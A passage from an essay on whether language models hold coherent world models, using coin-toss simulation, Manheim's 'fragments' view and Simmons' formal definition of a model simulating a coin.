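By the standard of this second paper, failing at coin tosses counts against a model, but tossing is only one of several tasks that depend on the same odds. A model that can use 70/30 odds to judge a list of tosses but not to produce one has knowledge that transfers poorly. The training experiments of Arabi and colleagues also suggest poor transfer. Their small model improved much less on new families of distributions than on the ones it was trained on, although a general grasp of how to follow stated odds should have helped with both.

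### Many fragments

Manheim (2023), in *LLMs Don't Have a Coherent Model of the World*, thinks this unevenness is typical. He compares a language model to an improvising actor who switches characters to suit the scene. It plays a physics student when asked a physics question, and can switch to another character when the conversation changes. Each character has its own partial model of the world.

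People also use many models of the world. Someone choosing a restaurant reads reviews rather than simulating the kitchen atom by atom, even if everything in it obeys physics. Manheim takes coherence to mean knowing which model applies and when to change it, and he argues that language models switch between models without reliable control. For example, he doubts that a language model asked for the kinetic energy of a bludger, a flying ball from the Harry Potter books, keeps fantasy and reality apart.

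A commenter objected that GPT-3.5 had clearly placed the ball in the Harry Potter universe, and that a physicist might answer the same way. The commenter blamed false answers on training that rewards a confident attempt over "I don't know". Manheim replied that models contain "a bunch of fragments" and no single coherent whole, but that he wasn't denying that they contain world models.

Toss failures fit this view better than they fit any other. A model that writes "50%" when asked for the odds, a balanced list when asked for 20 tosses and "heads" when asked for a single toss seems to draw on separate learned patterns. The differences between languages are especially good evidence, because only the wording of the task changes.

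However, the view fits almost any inconsistency. Wagner and Abend would say that stating the odds and giving one answer are different tasks, which a single coherent model could handle differently. To separate the two explanations, researchers could ask GPT 5.1 for the coin's odds in each language as well as for tosses. If it gave 50% every time, its belief about the coin would be stable and the inconsistency would arise when it picks a side. If the odds also varied by language, the case for fragments would be much stronger. Tests of whether separate probability judgements agree, such as Potash's, address Manheim's claim more directly than tosses do.

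### When does a model simulate a coin?

A language model can also imitate a coin successfully without containing a model of one. *Heads or Tails: A Simple Example of Causal Abstractive Simulation* (Simmons, 2025) gives a formal account of what successful imitation requires. The account involves the coin, the language model and an observer, who has an idea of how the coin works, chooses the prompts and decides which outputs count as heads or tails.

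In the example, the observer believes that a coin is always in a state that will cause either heads or tails, and that each state is equally likely. The observer is equally likely to write "flip a coin", "toss a coin" or "simulate a coin", and counts only the words "Heads" and "Tails" as results. The model simulates the coin for this observer if

$$M_O(\Pr\nolimits_O)=\tau\bigl(M_L(\Pr\nolimits_L)\bigr)$$

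The left side is the distribution of results the observer expects from the coin. On the right, $M_L(\Pr_L)$ is the distribution of the language model's outputs, and *τ* is the observer's rule for translating outputs into results. Real models rarely match exactly, so Simmons also allows an approximate version, where the difference between the two sides must be smaller than a limit that someone has to choose.

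Simmons shows three ways a model can fail to simulate a fair coin. First, a model that gives heads and tails odds of 51/49 will always say "Heads" if the software picks the most likely token, missing the target by 50 percentage points. Drawing at random from the two most likely tokens reduces the miss to about one point. Second, a model with odds of 90/10 fails even with random drawing. Third, a model that answers "H" and "T" with equal probability fails for an observer who doesn't recognise those letters but would succeed for one who does, so the observer is arguably to blame.

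The definition has a gap because it compares only the overall distributions. Suppose a model always answers "Heads" to "flip a coin", always answers "Tails" to "toss a coin", and gives each answer half the time when asked to simulate a coin toss. Heads comes up half the time over the three equally common prompts, so the model passes. But it isn't behaving like a fair coin, because the wording of two of the prompts determines the answer. The example also covers only single tosses, so it doesn't test whether one toss influences the next.

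Toss failures are direct evidence about simulation in this sense. GPT-4o gave one side in 97.5% of its single tosses, which is 47.5 points away from a fair coin and more than any reasonable limit would allow. But the definition covers only outputs, so a one-line program that calls a random number generator would simulate the coin perfectly despite having no world model.

The causal part of the account could support a more revealing test, which Simmons mentions but leaves aside. If a person places a coin heads up instead of tossing it, the result is no longer random. An experimenter could describe many such changes to a model, including two-headed coins and rigged tosses, and check whether its answers change correctly. If they did, that would show the model represents how the coin works, even if it answered "heads" to every ordinary toss.
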